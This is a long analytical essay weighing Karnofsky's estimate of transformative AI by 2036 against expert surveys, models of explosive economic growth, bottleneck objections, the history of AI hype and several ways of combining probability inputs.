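The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a separate panel that repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) over three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026 about AGI, which it defines as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allows the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent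 human labour.

This milestone is easier than high-level machine intelligence in some ways, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. It is harder than Davidson's AGI in one respect, because someone must be selling the system.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

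Multiplying the experts' probabilities for each date by 80% gives a rough unconditional forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The figure for 2060 is a little over 50%, close to Karnofsky's 2021 estimate of about 50%, and his "more than 10%" by 2036 is also consistent with the forecast. But the two sets of forecasts concern different milestones, and the panelists were predicting what other panelists would agree on, not simply what would exist. The institute revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after critics pointed out that it had blurred this distinction for an earlier question.

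The institute also asked a question much closer to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's scale, on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Their combined estimate was a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, four years after Karnofsky's date. Superforecasters gave about 32%.

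These figures are higher than the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Panelists may believe that AI could transform the world without meeting the institute's definition of AGI, which would make the two sets of answers consistent. The comparison is also between averages and medians. The wording may also have changed people's answers, as it did in 2016.

Forecasts also depend on who is asked. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast among participants in the project's 2025 forecasting exercise was 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The participants were interested enough in AI forecasting to join, so they probably don't represent researchers in general.

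Experts have recently tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. In 2016 the surveyed researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2024, which was about right. By 2022, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, they had pushed the date to around 2027, although AI could do this by 2024 at the latest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a more extreme example, in which the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

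Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, AI experts somewhat less, and only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it is unclear by how much, because a model can beat expectations on benchmarks while the last few tasks in a demanding definition of AGI remain difficult.

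### No consensus for or against

Karnofsky first claimed that his estimate did not contradict any expert consensus. His probabilities were close to those in the survey, and outside specialists had reviewed most of the technical reports. Some reviewers disagreed with important points, but Karnofsky did not think any report contradicted something experts clearly agreed on.

The survey supports this claim mainly because its respondents disagreed so much. If no consensus exists, an estimate of 1% or 40% by 2036 doesn't contradict one either. The claim is a reply to anyone who thinks experts have already ruled out transformative AI by 2036, but it isn't a reason to prefer Karnofsky's number.

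He also accepted that his view lacked a strong consensus like the one that supports action on climate change. He thought this was because no field of experts studied the question. The reports drew on AI, neuroscience, animal behaviour, philosophy, economics and history, and no job or qualification covers all of these.

Karnofsky did not think AI researchers could fill the gap on their own. He compared relying on them to asking solar panel or oil companies to forecast climate change. Such companies know part of the answer, but building a technology is different from forecasting its future. Grace and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their respondents, though experts in AI research, might lack forecasting skill. In the original paper they had cited a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They were more hopeful about predicting AI, because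 progress in many technologies has been fairly regular over long periods.

Karnofsky doubted that forecasting transformative AI suited an academic field. He thought it was more like forecasting an election, which is a narrower and more practical job than studying how governments and voters interact, as political scientists do. Universities might therefore never produce the experts that sceptics were waiting for.

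Karnofsky put the survey in the first row of his table, but he doubted how much thought the respondents had given the question and whether they had the right expertise. The survey can still help show that his estimate was not eccentric, but it is weak evidence that the estimate was right.

His claim that there is no field is less true now than it was in 2021. Forecasters run regular panels, compare their methods and check some of their predictions, but they have not reached agreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

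### Three reasons to act anyway

Karnofsky described a sceptic who finds the whole idea too wild. To the sceptic, believing that you live in the most important century looks like self-delusion. The sceptic doesn't feel able to judge the arguments and worries that the group discussing them is "small, homogeneous and insular". So the sceptic decides to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus.

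Karnofsky sympathised with all of this except the decision to wait. He agreed that the group was too small and too uniform, and said he had sometimes felt the same unease. He gave three reasons for acting before a consensus forms.

The first was that there might not be time to wait for a consensus. Karnofsky feared that transformative AI could be like the COVID-19 pandemic, but slower and with higher stakes: the best available analysis suggests something big is coming, but institutions have no routine for dealing with it. He also asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had only recently started rising and that climate science did not yet exist. In that situation, he argued, it would be a serious mistake to wait decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions.

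The argument for acting before experts agree partly depends on the estimate it is meant to support, because if transformative AI is a century away, there is plenty of time to wait for experts. But even a 5% chance of something this important within 15 years could justify starting work now. The argument is strongest for steps that are cheap or easy to reverse, such as funding research, and weaker for steps that would be very costly if transformative AI turned out to be far away. Karnofsky didn't say here how much action would be justified without a consensus.

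Karnofsky's second reason was that publishing the argument might be the best way to find its flaws. He cited Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Open Philanthropy's early ideas had been too vague for anyone to refute, so it wrote the reports and commissioned outside reviews. Karnofsky thought his hypothesis had survived, and he believed it more strongly than before.

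He recognised that the best critics might find the subject too silly to spend time on. They would have more reason to examine the hypothesis if it became better known and more influential, so he thought promoting it was a sensible next step even for someone who only wanted to prove it false.

Publication attracted critics. In 2026, a reader found a possible error in Cotra's starting point, which is the kind of discovery Karnofsky hoped for, although it came more than five years after the draft appeared. But publicity also attracts supporters, and those who build careers on an idea as it gains influence may be less willing to look for its flaws. Publishing precise claims and rewarding good criticism would bring scrutiny without requiring wider acceptance first.

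It is also hard to know how much it means that the reports survived review, because Open Philanthropy commissioned the reviews and Karnofsky, whose belief was being tested, judged the result. Two of the pieces in his table, Roodman's projection of economic growth and Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts, had no such review, though much of Roodman's analysis appeared in a later report that did.

Karnofsky's third reason was that a general demand for consensus would block true new ideas along with false ones. When he worked at GiveWell, people sometimes told him that its standards of evidence, such as randomised trials, could exclude some of the best ways to do good, and he came to agree. He recommended asking when your own standard of evidence would fail, and whether those are cases where you would especially want it to succeed. He was willing to accept some risk of self-delusion "in exchange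 for doing the right thing when it counts most."

Karnofsky also argued that if everyone ignored ideas without a strong consensus behind them, no fringe idea could ever become accepted. This doesn't quite follow, because specialists can investigate an idea for years before anyone else acts on it, and many scientific ideas win acceptance that way. A sceptic could therefore support much more research on AI timelines and still refuse to base other decisions on the results. His argument about time is a stronger reply to such a sceptic.

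The third argument also needs a limit, because the same reasoning could support many false predictions of disaster or utopia. Karnofsky's limit was that people should first investigate as much as they reasonably can and find no flaw except the lack of consensus. This test is demanding for experts but easy for most readers, who could miss the flaw in almost any long technical argument. If a reader can't judge the biological anchors model, their failure to refute it is little evidence that it is right.

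### How much the survey widens the circle

The worry about a small group applies directly to the ten percent estimate, since most of the reports behind it came from colleagues at one funder. The survey was not fully independent either, since Open Philanthropy was one of three organisations that Grace and colleagues thanked for supporting it. Grace argued that funders were unlikely to have biased the survey's later rounds, because money for such surveys was easy to find and much of it went to paying respondents.

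The survey answers came from hundreds of researchers who had no part in Karnofsky's discussions, so they are a better check on insularity than any of the reports. They make it hard to argue that only a small circle of friends took early dates seriously. But when asked about jobs, more than half of the respondents gave probabilities for 2036 far below his ten percent minimum. A sceptic in 2021 could reasonably have found outside opinion compatible with that figure without taking it as support.

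Concern about advanced AI has since spread well beyond that circle. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. These researchers and the 2026 panelists had seen five years of progress that Karnofsky had not, and many had probably read the arguments he and his colleagues published. Their agreement makes an early date easier to believe today, but it can't show how well the small group of 2021 reasoned from what it knew then.

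## Economic growth, history and the burden of proof

Good evidence may not be enough to make a claim likely if it was very improbable to begin with. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely to turn up if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Someone who started at 10% should move to about 53%, but someone who started at 0.1% should move only to about 1%. Karnofsky therefore treated the burden of proof as a separate question.

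Apart from Davidson's 8%, the inputs under this heading concern economic growth, the odds of living in an unusually important century, and the history of hype about AI. None of these three provided a probability for 2036, but they could still affect the estimate. A good answer to an objection would only keep the probability from falling, whereas new evidence that powerful AI is close would raise it.

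### The long acceleration

Since 1900 the world economy has grown by about 3% a year. AI that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did would presumably make the economy grow much faster. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, considers growth of 30% a year, which he calls explosive. At that rate the economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Strong economic reasons to rule out explosive growth would also cast doubt on transformative AI.

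Growth of about 3% looks less like a law of nature over a longer period. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) studies estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series begins at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, or $400 a year for each of 4 million people. It ends at $74 trillion, twice the figure for 2000. The early numbers are rough, but most people before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so estimating output for those years mostly means estimating population.

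An economy that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. Over these 12,000 years, the doublings came faster and faster. The curve that Roodman fitted has roughly this equation, reconstructed here from the output levels he gives for it:

output = *C*/(2047 − year)^1.8

*C* is a constant. The growth rate on this curve is about 1.8/(2047 − year), which comes to 0.2% a year in 1000 CE, 1.2% in 1900 and 6.4% in 2019. It reaches 30% in about 2041. Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate rises by nearly half, so the next doubling takes about two thirds as long. The doubling that starts in 2000 takes 15 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that takes 7. Infinitely many doublings fit in before 2047, so output on the curve becomes infinite that year.

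Roodman did not expect that to happen. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. Population growth instead halved between 1968 and 2020. Roodman took the infinity to mean that the model must stop applying at some point, although growth could become enormous before then.

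The curve also has some support in economic theory. Roodman gives an example that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. If people invest enough over a generation to double the labour, capital and skills, output doubles, because the world has in effect built a second copy of its economy. If they also double technology, each unit of the other inputs produces twice as much, so output quadruples to 4. The next generation therefore has four times as much to invest and adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input triples from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

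Technology allows growth to speed up because any number of people can use the same idea at once. If technology stayed the same, doubling every other input would only double output, and growth would not speed up.

To allow for wars, plagues and lucky inventions, Roodman added randomness to the model and simulated 10,000 possible futures from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance of no explosion was 1 in 10⁶⁹, though a footnote explains that this figure leaves out any uncertainty about whether the model is right. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, output soared and then collapsed.

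### Steady growth since the nineteenth century

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports the forecast from Roodman's model for the first year of 30% growth. The median is 2043, with a 10% chance by 2034 and a 90% chance by 2065. Karnofsky's summary table gives the projection as "2043-2065", from the median to the 90% date, which omits the earlier half of the forecast. The model also gives a 30% chance by 2039, and linear interpolation between 2034 and 2039 puts the chance by 2036 at about 18%. Taken literally, the forecast supports a higher figure than Karnofsky's ten percent.

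There are good reasons not to take it literally. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 1.8% a year since 1870, with no sign of speeding up. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* points out that electricity, modern chemistry and computers all arrived in that time, yet their effects are hard to see on a chart of economic growth. Growth in world output has held up better than the richest countries alone would suggest, partly because poorer countries such as China have been catching up.

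Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing its projection with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated paths, which suggests that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier pattern. The four figures since 1990 were all lower than the model's median projection. In 2019, when the forecast began, the fitted curve already implied growth at about twice the actual rate.

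Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate. Each time the economy grows by 60%, the variant picks a change in the growth rate at random from those that followed similar increases in the past, with recent changes more likely to be picked.

| Chance that explosive growth has begun | Roodman's model | Davidson's variant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
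| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |
| 90% | 2065 | never reached |

The variant delays the median by 50 years but the 10% date by only two. Davidson wrote that he doesn't take the precise numbers "seriously at all", so the result gives little independent support for ten percent by 2036. The early probability comes from runs in which growth happens to jump repeatedly by as much as it did in the fastest periods of the past. The calculation doesn't consider AI, and anyone who expects ordinary growth to continue for another decade should lower the resulting probability.

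Davidson also had an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richer countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier. More output then produced richer people instead of more people, which broke the loop. If this is right, Roodman's curve no longer describes how the economy grows.

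The evidence for the loop is mixed. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had no contact with one another for thousands of years, including Tasmania and the Americas. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the theory predicts. But the early output figures are so poor that growth could have been almost flat until about 1500 and then risen once, over several centuries. A single rise would give much less reason to expect another soon.

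Roodman's work is therefore a good answer to someone who assumes growth will always be about 3%. Growth has changed a lot before, and people who extrapolated from their own century would have been badly wrong. But the fit can't show when growth will next change, so it gives little reason to raise the probability for 2036.

### If machines did all the work

Davidson began with Cotra's high probabilities for transformative AI this century and asked whether economics gave strong reason to dismiss them. His main argument is that advanced AI could restart a feedback loop that broke in about 1880, in which more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. Machines would take the place of the extra people.

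At present, investment in machines runs into diminishing returns. If a company keeps buying laptops, it eventually has more than its staff can use. But if machines can also do the work of the staff, every new machine adds to the workforce. In the simplest case, output depends only on the number of machines, *K*, and the level of technology, *A*:

output = *A* × *K*

If people always invest a share *s* of output in new machines, the number of machines grows at the rate *s* × *A*. This growth is steady and exponential if technology is fixed, but the growth rate keeps rising if technology improves.

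Technology is also becoming harder to improve. Davidson uses an estimate by Bloom and colleagues, based on 80 years of American data, which implies that the growth rate of technology is proportional to

research effort/*A*^3.1

Each time technology doubles, researchers must put in about 8.6 times as much effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. Human researchers can't keep increasing their effort that much once the population stops growing. But if machines do the research, the effort grows with the number of machines.

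The following example assumes that the number of machines initially grows by 5% a year. The figures are illustrative and come from solving the two equations together.

| Level of technology | Growth in the number of machines | Time until technology doubles again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% a year | about 40 years |
| 2 | 10% a year | about 20 years |
| 4 | 20% a year | about 10 years |
| 8 | 40% a year | about 5 years |

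Each doubling of technology requires far more research than the last, but it also doubles the rate at which machines, and therefore researchers, multiply. The second effect outweighs the first, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Davidson notes that when machines do all the production, growth accelerates no matter how steeply the returns to research diminish.

Automating research alone would not be enough in this model. If people still had to make all the goods, output would grow only as fast as technology, and the machines could not make up for how quickly new ideas became harder to find. Davidson accepted this but expected automated researchers to automate production too.

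He found similar results in many standard growth models once he assumed that machines could replace workers. He thought that without such AI, growth would most likely slow, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers.

In the example, growth in output takes about 65 years to reach 30% a year. It would take less than half as long if the number of machines initially grew by 10% a year. Davidson found that in several models growth took a few decades to reach 30% even with robots that could do any job, although he suspected the real delay would be years rather than decades. Transformative AI could therefore exist by 2036 even if explosive growth had not yet begun.

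### Bottlenecks

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones worked out the main counterargument in 2017. When an economy needs many tasks, the ones that are hardest to improve limit its growth. Davidson illustrates this with a cheese sandwich. If machines make the bread and the cheese almost instantly but a person still has to put them together, sandwiches can be made only as fast as that person works.

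Benjamin Jones applied this argument to Davidson's report in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, concluding that the more an economy improves at some things, the more its growth depends on everything else. Agriculture used to make up about half of the American economy. Its productivity has risen so much that in 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, but food became so cheap that agriculture now makes up a couple of percent of the economy. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30% a year for decades, yet overall US productivity growth seems, if anything, to be slowing.

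He doubted that automating every task would fix this. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a city with twice as many of them would not get anyone to work twice as fast. Getting there faster would require a new way to travel, which somebody would have to invent, and inventions often need experiments. If an AI system's theory could be tested only with a larger particle collider, everyone would have to wait for people or machines to build one.

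Jones and Davidson disagreed about how tight the bottlenecks are. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of the economy's tasks, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson's calculation gave a fourfold increase. In a standard formula for combining two equal groups of tasks,

output = (½*x*^ρ + ½*y*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If ρ is negative and *y* becomes infinite, output reaches 2^(−1/ρ) times its original level. Davidson used a ρ of −½, which gives four. To get Jones's 50% from the same formula, ρ has to be about −1.7, which makes the tasks much harder to substitute for one another.

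At 30% a year, an economy grows by half in about eighteen months and quadruples in a little over five years. By either calculation, automating half of the tasks could produce only a short burst of explosive growth. When Davidson estimates the probability of explosive growth in an appendix, he counts only growth that lasts more than ten years, and ten years at 30% would multiply output about fourteenfold. The disagreement over ρ therefore matters less than whether AI can keep automating the remaining tasks.

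Davidson thought AI might make 30% annual growth possible. He suggested that AI researchers could invent construction robots or life-extending treatments that people would pay a lot for. He added that some people already consume more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while average output per person is about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level would require a hundredfold increase in output, or about 18 years of growth at 30%, but no new kinds of product. Jones replied that poor countries already fail to use much existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems.

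The two also disagreed about the historical precedent. Davidson had argued that growth rose tenfold from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise to 30% should not be unthinkable. Jones objected that the ratio depends on a very uncertain early figure. If growth was close to zero for most of history, it has already risen by an almost infinite factor, and nobody would infer that it could do so again. He thought history showed only that growth could rise by about three percentage points. Davidson answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth. His answer is a fair objection to calling 30% growth impossible, but it doesn't show that such growth is likely.

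Jones also expected politics to slow automation, since doctors, lawyers and government employees would fight to keep their jobs. Davidson agreed that this could cause long delays, but thought it could not hold growth back forever, because a single region that allowed full automation would eventually outgrow the others. Delays still matter much more to a forecast for 2036 than to one for 2100.

Jones praised the report as balanced and clear but declined to give a probability. He considered 30% growth very unlikely, though he found a limited period of it, such as a decade, more plausible than what he had taken Davidson's original wording to mean.

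### A conclusion about the century

Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and gave it a probability above 10%. He got this lower bound by multiplying a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a more than one-in-three chance that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix he put his actual estimate at about 30%, but added that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He put the chance that growth would slow to below 1.5% a year at about 40%.

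The 30% estimate depends on a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job that a person can do remotely. Davidson derived this from the survey of AI researchers, Cotra's model and his own estimate based on past effort. Karnofsky based his probabilities for 2036 on the same three inputs, so treating the growth report as additional evidence that AI will arrive would count them twice. The report's new contribution concerns what would happen to the economy afterwards.

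Some of the economic evidence in the report counts against transformative AI arriving as early as 2036. The economist William Nordhaus proposed seven tests for whether computing was about to make growth explode, such as whether productivity was growing faster and whether a rising share of income was going to the owners of capital. In American data up to 2014, five of the tests suggested no movement towards explosive growth. The other two suggested movement so slow that explosive growth would arrive around 2100. Davidson took this as a reason to doubt explosive growth before about 2040, although new technologies can take decades to show up in economic statistics.

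How much this should lower the estimate for 2036 depends on the definition of transformative AI. Davidson notes that Cotra's draft used the term for AI that makes the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year. If that growth has to happen by 2036, Nordhaus's results are direct evidence against it. Karnofsky's definition allows the economic effects to come later, so Nordhaus's results matter less for his estimate.

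The report also complicates his claim that the estimate contradicted no expert consensus. Davidson found a survey in which every economic expert was at least 90% confident that average growth in output per person would stay below 5% a year until 2100. A distribution fitted to their answers gives explosive growth a probability far below 1%. But the survey included no questions about extreme outcomes and did not mention advanced AI, and the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. They had therefore not necessarily considered and rejected the argument for explosive growth.

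Karnofsky fairly summarizes the report as finding that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. But Davidson's answer to the economic objection is much stronger for 2100 than for 2036.

### Economic work since 2021

Economists still disagree widely about how much AI will increase growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American output by less than 2% over ten years with forecasts of growth above 30% a year. They also discuss GATE, Epoch AI's model connecting economists' work on growth with AI researchers' work on automation. In its simulations, AI caused surges in growth more easily than Potlogea and Ho had expected, and the potential gains justified much larger investments in AI than developers were making.

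Acemoglu's figure and GATE's results need not contradict each other. AI that helps with a small part of people's work might add 2% over a decade, while AI that replaces nearly all workers might have the effect Davidson described. The forecasts then differ mainly over how much work AI will take over and how soon, which growth models take as an input rather than predict.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* reviews the main arguments for and against explosive growth and puts the odds of it happening by 2100 at about even. This is higher than Davidson's estimate, but the review warns against high confidence in either direction.

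### The most important century

Karnofsky argues in his series that this could be the most important century in history. Another objection, which doesn't depend on economics, is that a great many centuries could compete for that title. The philosopher William MacAskill developed it in a paper that Karnofsky's table cites. If humanity lasts a million years, there will be 10,000 centuries, and one picked at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most important. Someone who starts from that probability needs extraordinarily strong evidence to conclude that the most important century is this one.

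Karnofsky replied that there are many reasons to think this century is special, even before considering AI. One is the current rate of economic growth. If output grew by 3% a year for another 10,000 years, it would multiply by a factor of about 10¹²⁸, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth at today's rate must therefore be a brief episode in any very long history, and we live during it. If such growth can last only ten centuries, and the most important century is likely to be one of them, the starting probability is closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 10,000.

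This reply works because the objection assumes that we know nothing about which century we are in. The reply doesn't settle which of the fast-growing centuries matters most, and the growth figures alone give no reason to think the present one matters more than the next.

The objection also applies more to Karnofsky's larger thesis than to his estimate for 2036. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were changes as large as the one he forecasts, so a third such change would not have to make this century the most important.

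The estimated chance of another such change by 2036 depends on whether one measures history in years or by economic growth. There have been two in 12,000 years, and if they came at random at that rate, the chance of one in any 15-year period would be about 0.25%. But in Roodman's data, output doubled about nine times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and between six and seven times from 1820 to 2019. Measured in doublings, the world economy has already grown about three quarters as much since the second revolution as it did between the first and the second, so another would not be very early.

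Two past cases are too few for either calculation to produce a useful probability for 2036. Together, the calculations show that the rarity of such revolutions is a weak reason for a very low estimate. But they include no information about AI, so they can't justify raising the estimate to 10%.

### The record of AI hype

People have predicted human-level AI before and been wrong. In 1960, for example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that AI would soon be able to replace all human labour. If forecasters have repeatedly been too optimistic about AI, perhaps we should assume that today's forecasts are too.

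Muehlhauser investigated this view for Open Philanthropy. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, he finds that the hype seems to have peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known predictions from those years. One early period of excessive optimism is a weaker pattern than repeated booms in which experts made the same mistake.

It is still a reason for some caution. The forecasters of that period included leading researchers, and their successors may have the same incentives to believe that their work will soon succeed. But a correction for this should apply mainly to inputs that depend on researchers' opinions, such as the survey that gave about 20% for 2036, rather than to inputs such as the cost of computing and the size of the brain.

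Early predictions such as Simon's turned out to be wrong because decades passed without human-level AI. Davidson's estimate from past effort already takes those decades into account, so lowering his 8% just because those predictions failed would count the same evidence twice.

Muehlhauser's finding therefore makes the correction smaller, so the probability for 2036 falls less than it would if the usual story about hype were true. The finding can't raise the probability above what the other evidence supports, because even a perfect record of past forecasts would only be a reason to trust the forecasters.

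## How the inputs were combined and how much each weighed

Karnofsky gave no weights or rule for getting from the six rows of his table to his three probabilities, and he did not present the probabilities as the result of a calculation. He had listed all three on August 17, before publishing his posts on the survey and on biological anchors. He introduced the survey post as part of an account of the methods behind his view at the time.

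The weights therefore have to be inferred from Karnofsky's remarks about how much he trusted each input and from the published figures, which fit some combinations better than others.

### How far Karnofsky trusted each input

Cotra's biological anchors analysis counted for most, and Karnofsky described his beliefs about the timing of transformative AI as "largely based" on it. In his summary of her report, he called her method the best available for making a best guess and wrote that his own best guesses were similar to its results. He valued it because it uses facts where they exist and explicit assumptions elsewhere, so critics can dispute each assumption and later events can test it. The only other such method he knew of was Davidson's. He still didn't consider Cotra's forecast highly reliable, because the model was new and depended on several very uncertain estimates.

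He thought the model was more likely to put transformative AI too late than too early. But he also preferred to err on the side of caution, partly because of the burden of proof, so his estimate ended up close to the model's results.

Karnofsky seems not to have relied heavily on the survey, although its figures of about 20%, 50% and 70% look most like his own. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he called it consistent with his probabilities but "potentially not very informative", partly because the respondents' dates were inconsistent. They gave about 2061 for machines that could do every task, but about 2104 for machines that could automate AI research.

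Karnofsky used Davidson's 8% to judge how much evidence a forecast of transformative AI needs. He noted that Davidson's probabilities were lower than his own, "but not much lower", and concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous. "Not much lower" is fair for 2036, but Karnofsky's probabilities for 2060 and 2100 were more than three times Davidson's.

In the same post, he wrote that steady economic growth made him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. This is the clearest sign that a row about the burden of proof lowered his figure for that year, but he did not say by how much.

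### Three ways to reproduce the figures

The simplest way to combine the inputs is to average them. For 2036, they are 18% from Cotra, 20% from the survey and 8% from Davidson, which average 15%. Karnofsky's table gives only "more than 10%" for Cotra's model. The 18% comes from *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, where Simon and Vasco read her best guess from her draft in 2022. Cotra later remembered her view as roughly 15%, which would lower the average to 14%.

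Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The odds for the three inputs are 0.22, 0.25 and 0.087. The cube root of their product is 0.168, which corresponds to a probability of 14%.

Both results can survive large changes in the weights. If Davidson's figure has weight *w* and the other two share the rest equally, the average is

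(1 − *w*) × 19% + *w* × 8%.

This stays above 10% until *w* reaches 82%. With the geometric mean, the limit is about 75%. Even without the survey, Davidson's figure would need more than 80% of the weight to pull the average below 10%. Karnofsky considered Cotra's forecast the most informative, so he is very unlikely to have given Davidson's that much weight.

The weights are easier to infer from the later dates, where the inputs are further apart. For 2100, Cotra's model gives 80%, the survey gives 70% and Davidson gives 20%. Their average matches Karnofsky's two thirds if Davidson's figure gets about 15% of the weight. For 2060, the inputs are a little over 50%, about 50% and 13%, so Davidson's figure can have only about 5% of the weight if the average is to match Karnofsky's 50%.

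These two weights may not conflict, because Karnofsky's figures are rounded. A fixed weight of 15% gives 17% for 2036 and 46% for 2060, which he might still have called about 50%.

Karnofsky's account sounds more like adjusting one main forecast than averaging several. He lowered his probability for 2060 from 60–65% to 50% because of the burden of proof. That reduction multiplies the odds by between 0.54 and 0.67. Applying it to Cotra's forecasts lowers her 80% for 2100 to 68–73%, close to Karnofsky's two thirds, and her 18% for 2036 to 11–13%.

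"More than 10%" means something different under each reconstruction. If he averaged the inputs, his best guess for 2036 was probably around 17%, well above 10%. If he adjusted Cotra's forecast, his best guess may have been close to 10%. He also thought her model slightly understated the chance for 2036, which would raise the second estimate.

A third method, which Davidson recommended in an appendix, is to treat the result as a starting point and move towards the higher figures in the surveys or Cotra's report. The more readers trust those sources, the further they should move.

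The table shows how much the odds must rise to get from Davidson's central estimates to Karnofsky's figures:

| Year | Davidson's estimate | Karnofsky's figure | Required increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% (minimum) | 1.3 times |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 times |
| 2100 | 20% | two thirds | 8 times |

For anyone who accepts Davidson's central estimate, the claim of a 10% chance by 2036 is the easiest of the three to support. The other evidence needs to be only 1.3 times as likely if transformative AI is coming by then as if it isn't, compared with about seven or eight times as likely for the later dates.

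It is also more sensitive to that estimate. If someone rules out AGI before the end of 2025, Davidson's figure for 2036 falls to 4.6%, and the odds must rise by a factor of 2.3 to bring it to 10%. From Davidson's low estimate of 1%, they must rise by a factor of 11.

### What would break the floor

The calculations so far use each source's central figure for 2036, but Cotra and Davidson both gave wide ranges. Simon and Vasco quote Cotra's view that anything from about 2% to about 45% could be defensible. Davidson's estimates ran from 1% to 18%. The next table combines these figures with the survey's 20%, weighting each input equally.

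| Cotra | Survey | Davidson | Plain average | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 20% | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| 2% | 20% | 8% | 10% | 7% |
| 18% | 20% | 1% | 13% | 8% |
| 2% | 20% | 1% | 8% | 4% |
| 45% | 20% | 18% | 28% | 26% |

With the plain average, using Cotra's low figure reduces the combined estimate to exactly 10%, and the estimate falls clearly below 10% only when both low figures are used. Either low figure is enough to bring it clearly below 10% with the geometric mean, because this method gives very low probabilities much more influence.

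The plain average makes more sense for someone who thinks that one of the three inputs may be right but can't tell which. In that case, a near-zero estimate from one source shouldn't cancel a 20% estimate from another. The geometric mean appeals more to someone who thinks a very low estimate reflects information missing from the other sources.

Equal weights also understate how much the floor depends on Cotra's estimate. If her figure gets 65% of the weight, the survey 20% and Davidson's figure 15%, the weighted average of the central figures is 17%. These weights are only an illustration, but they fit Karnofsky's remarks better than equal ones. Changing only her figure, from 18% to 2%, lowers the average to 6.5%.

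Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance by 2036 below 10%. But Cotra, whose work he relied on most, thought that 2% could be defensible. The 10% floor is a reasonable summary of the central estimates, but they are too uncertain to show that someone who says 5% is wrong.

### The 2022 red-team exercise

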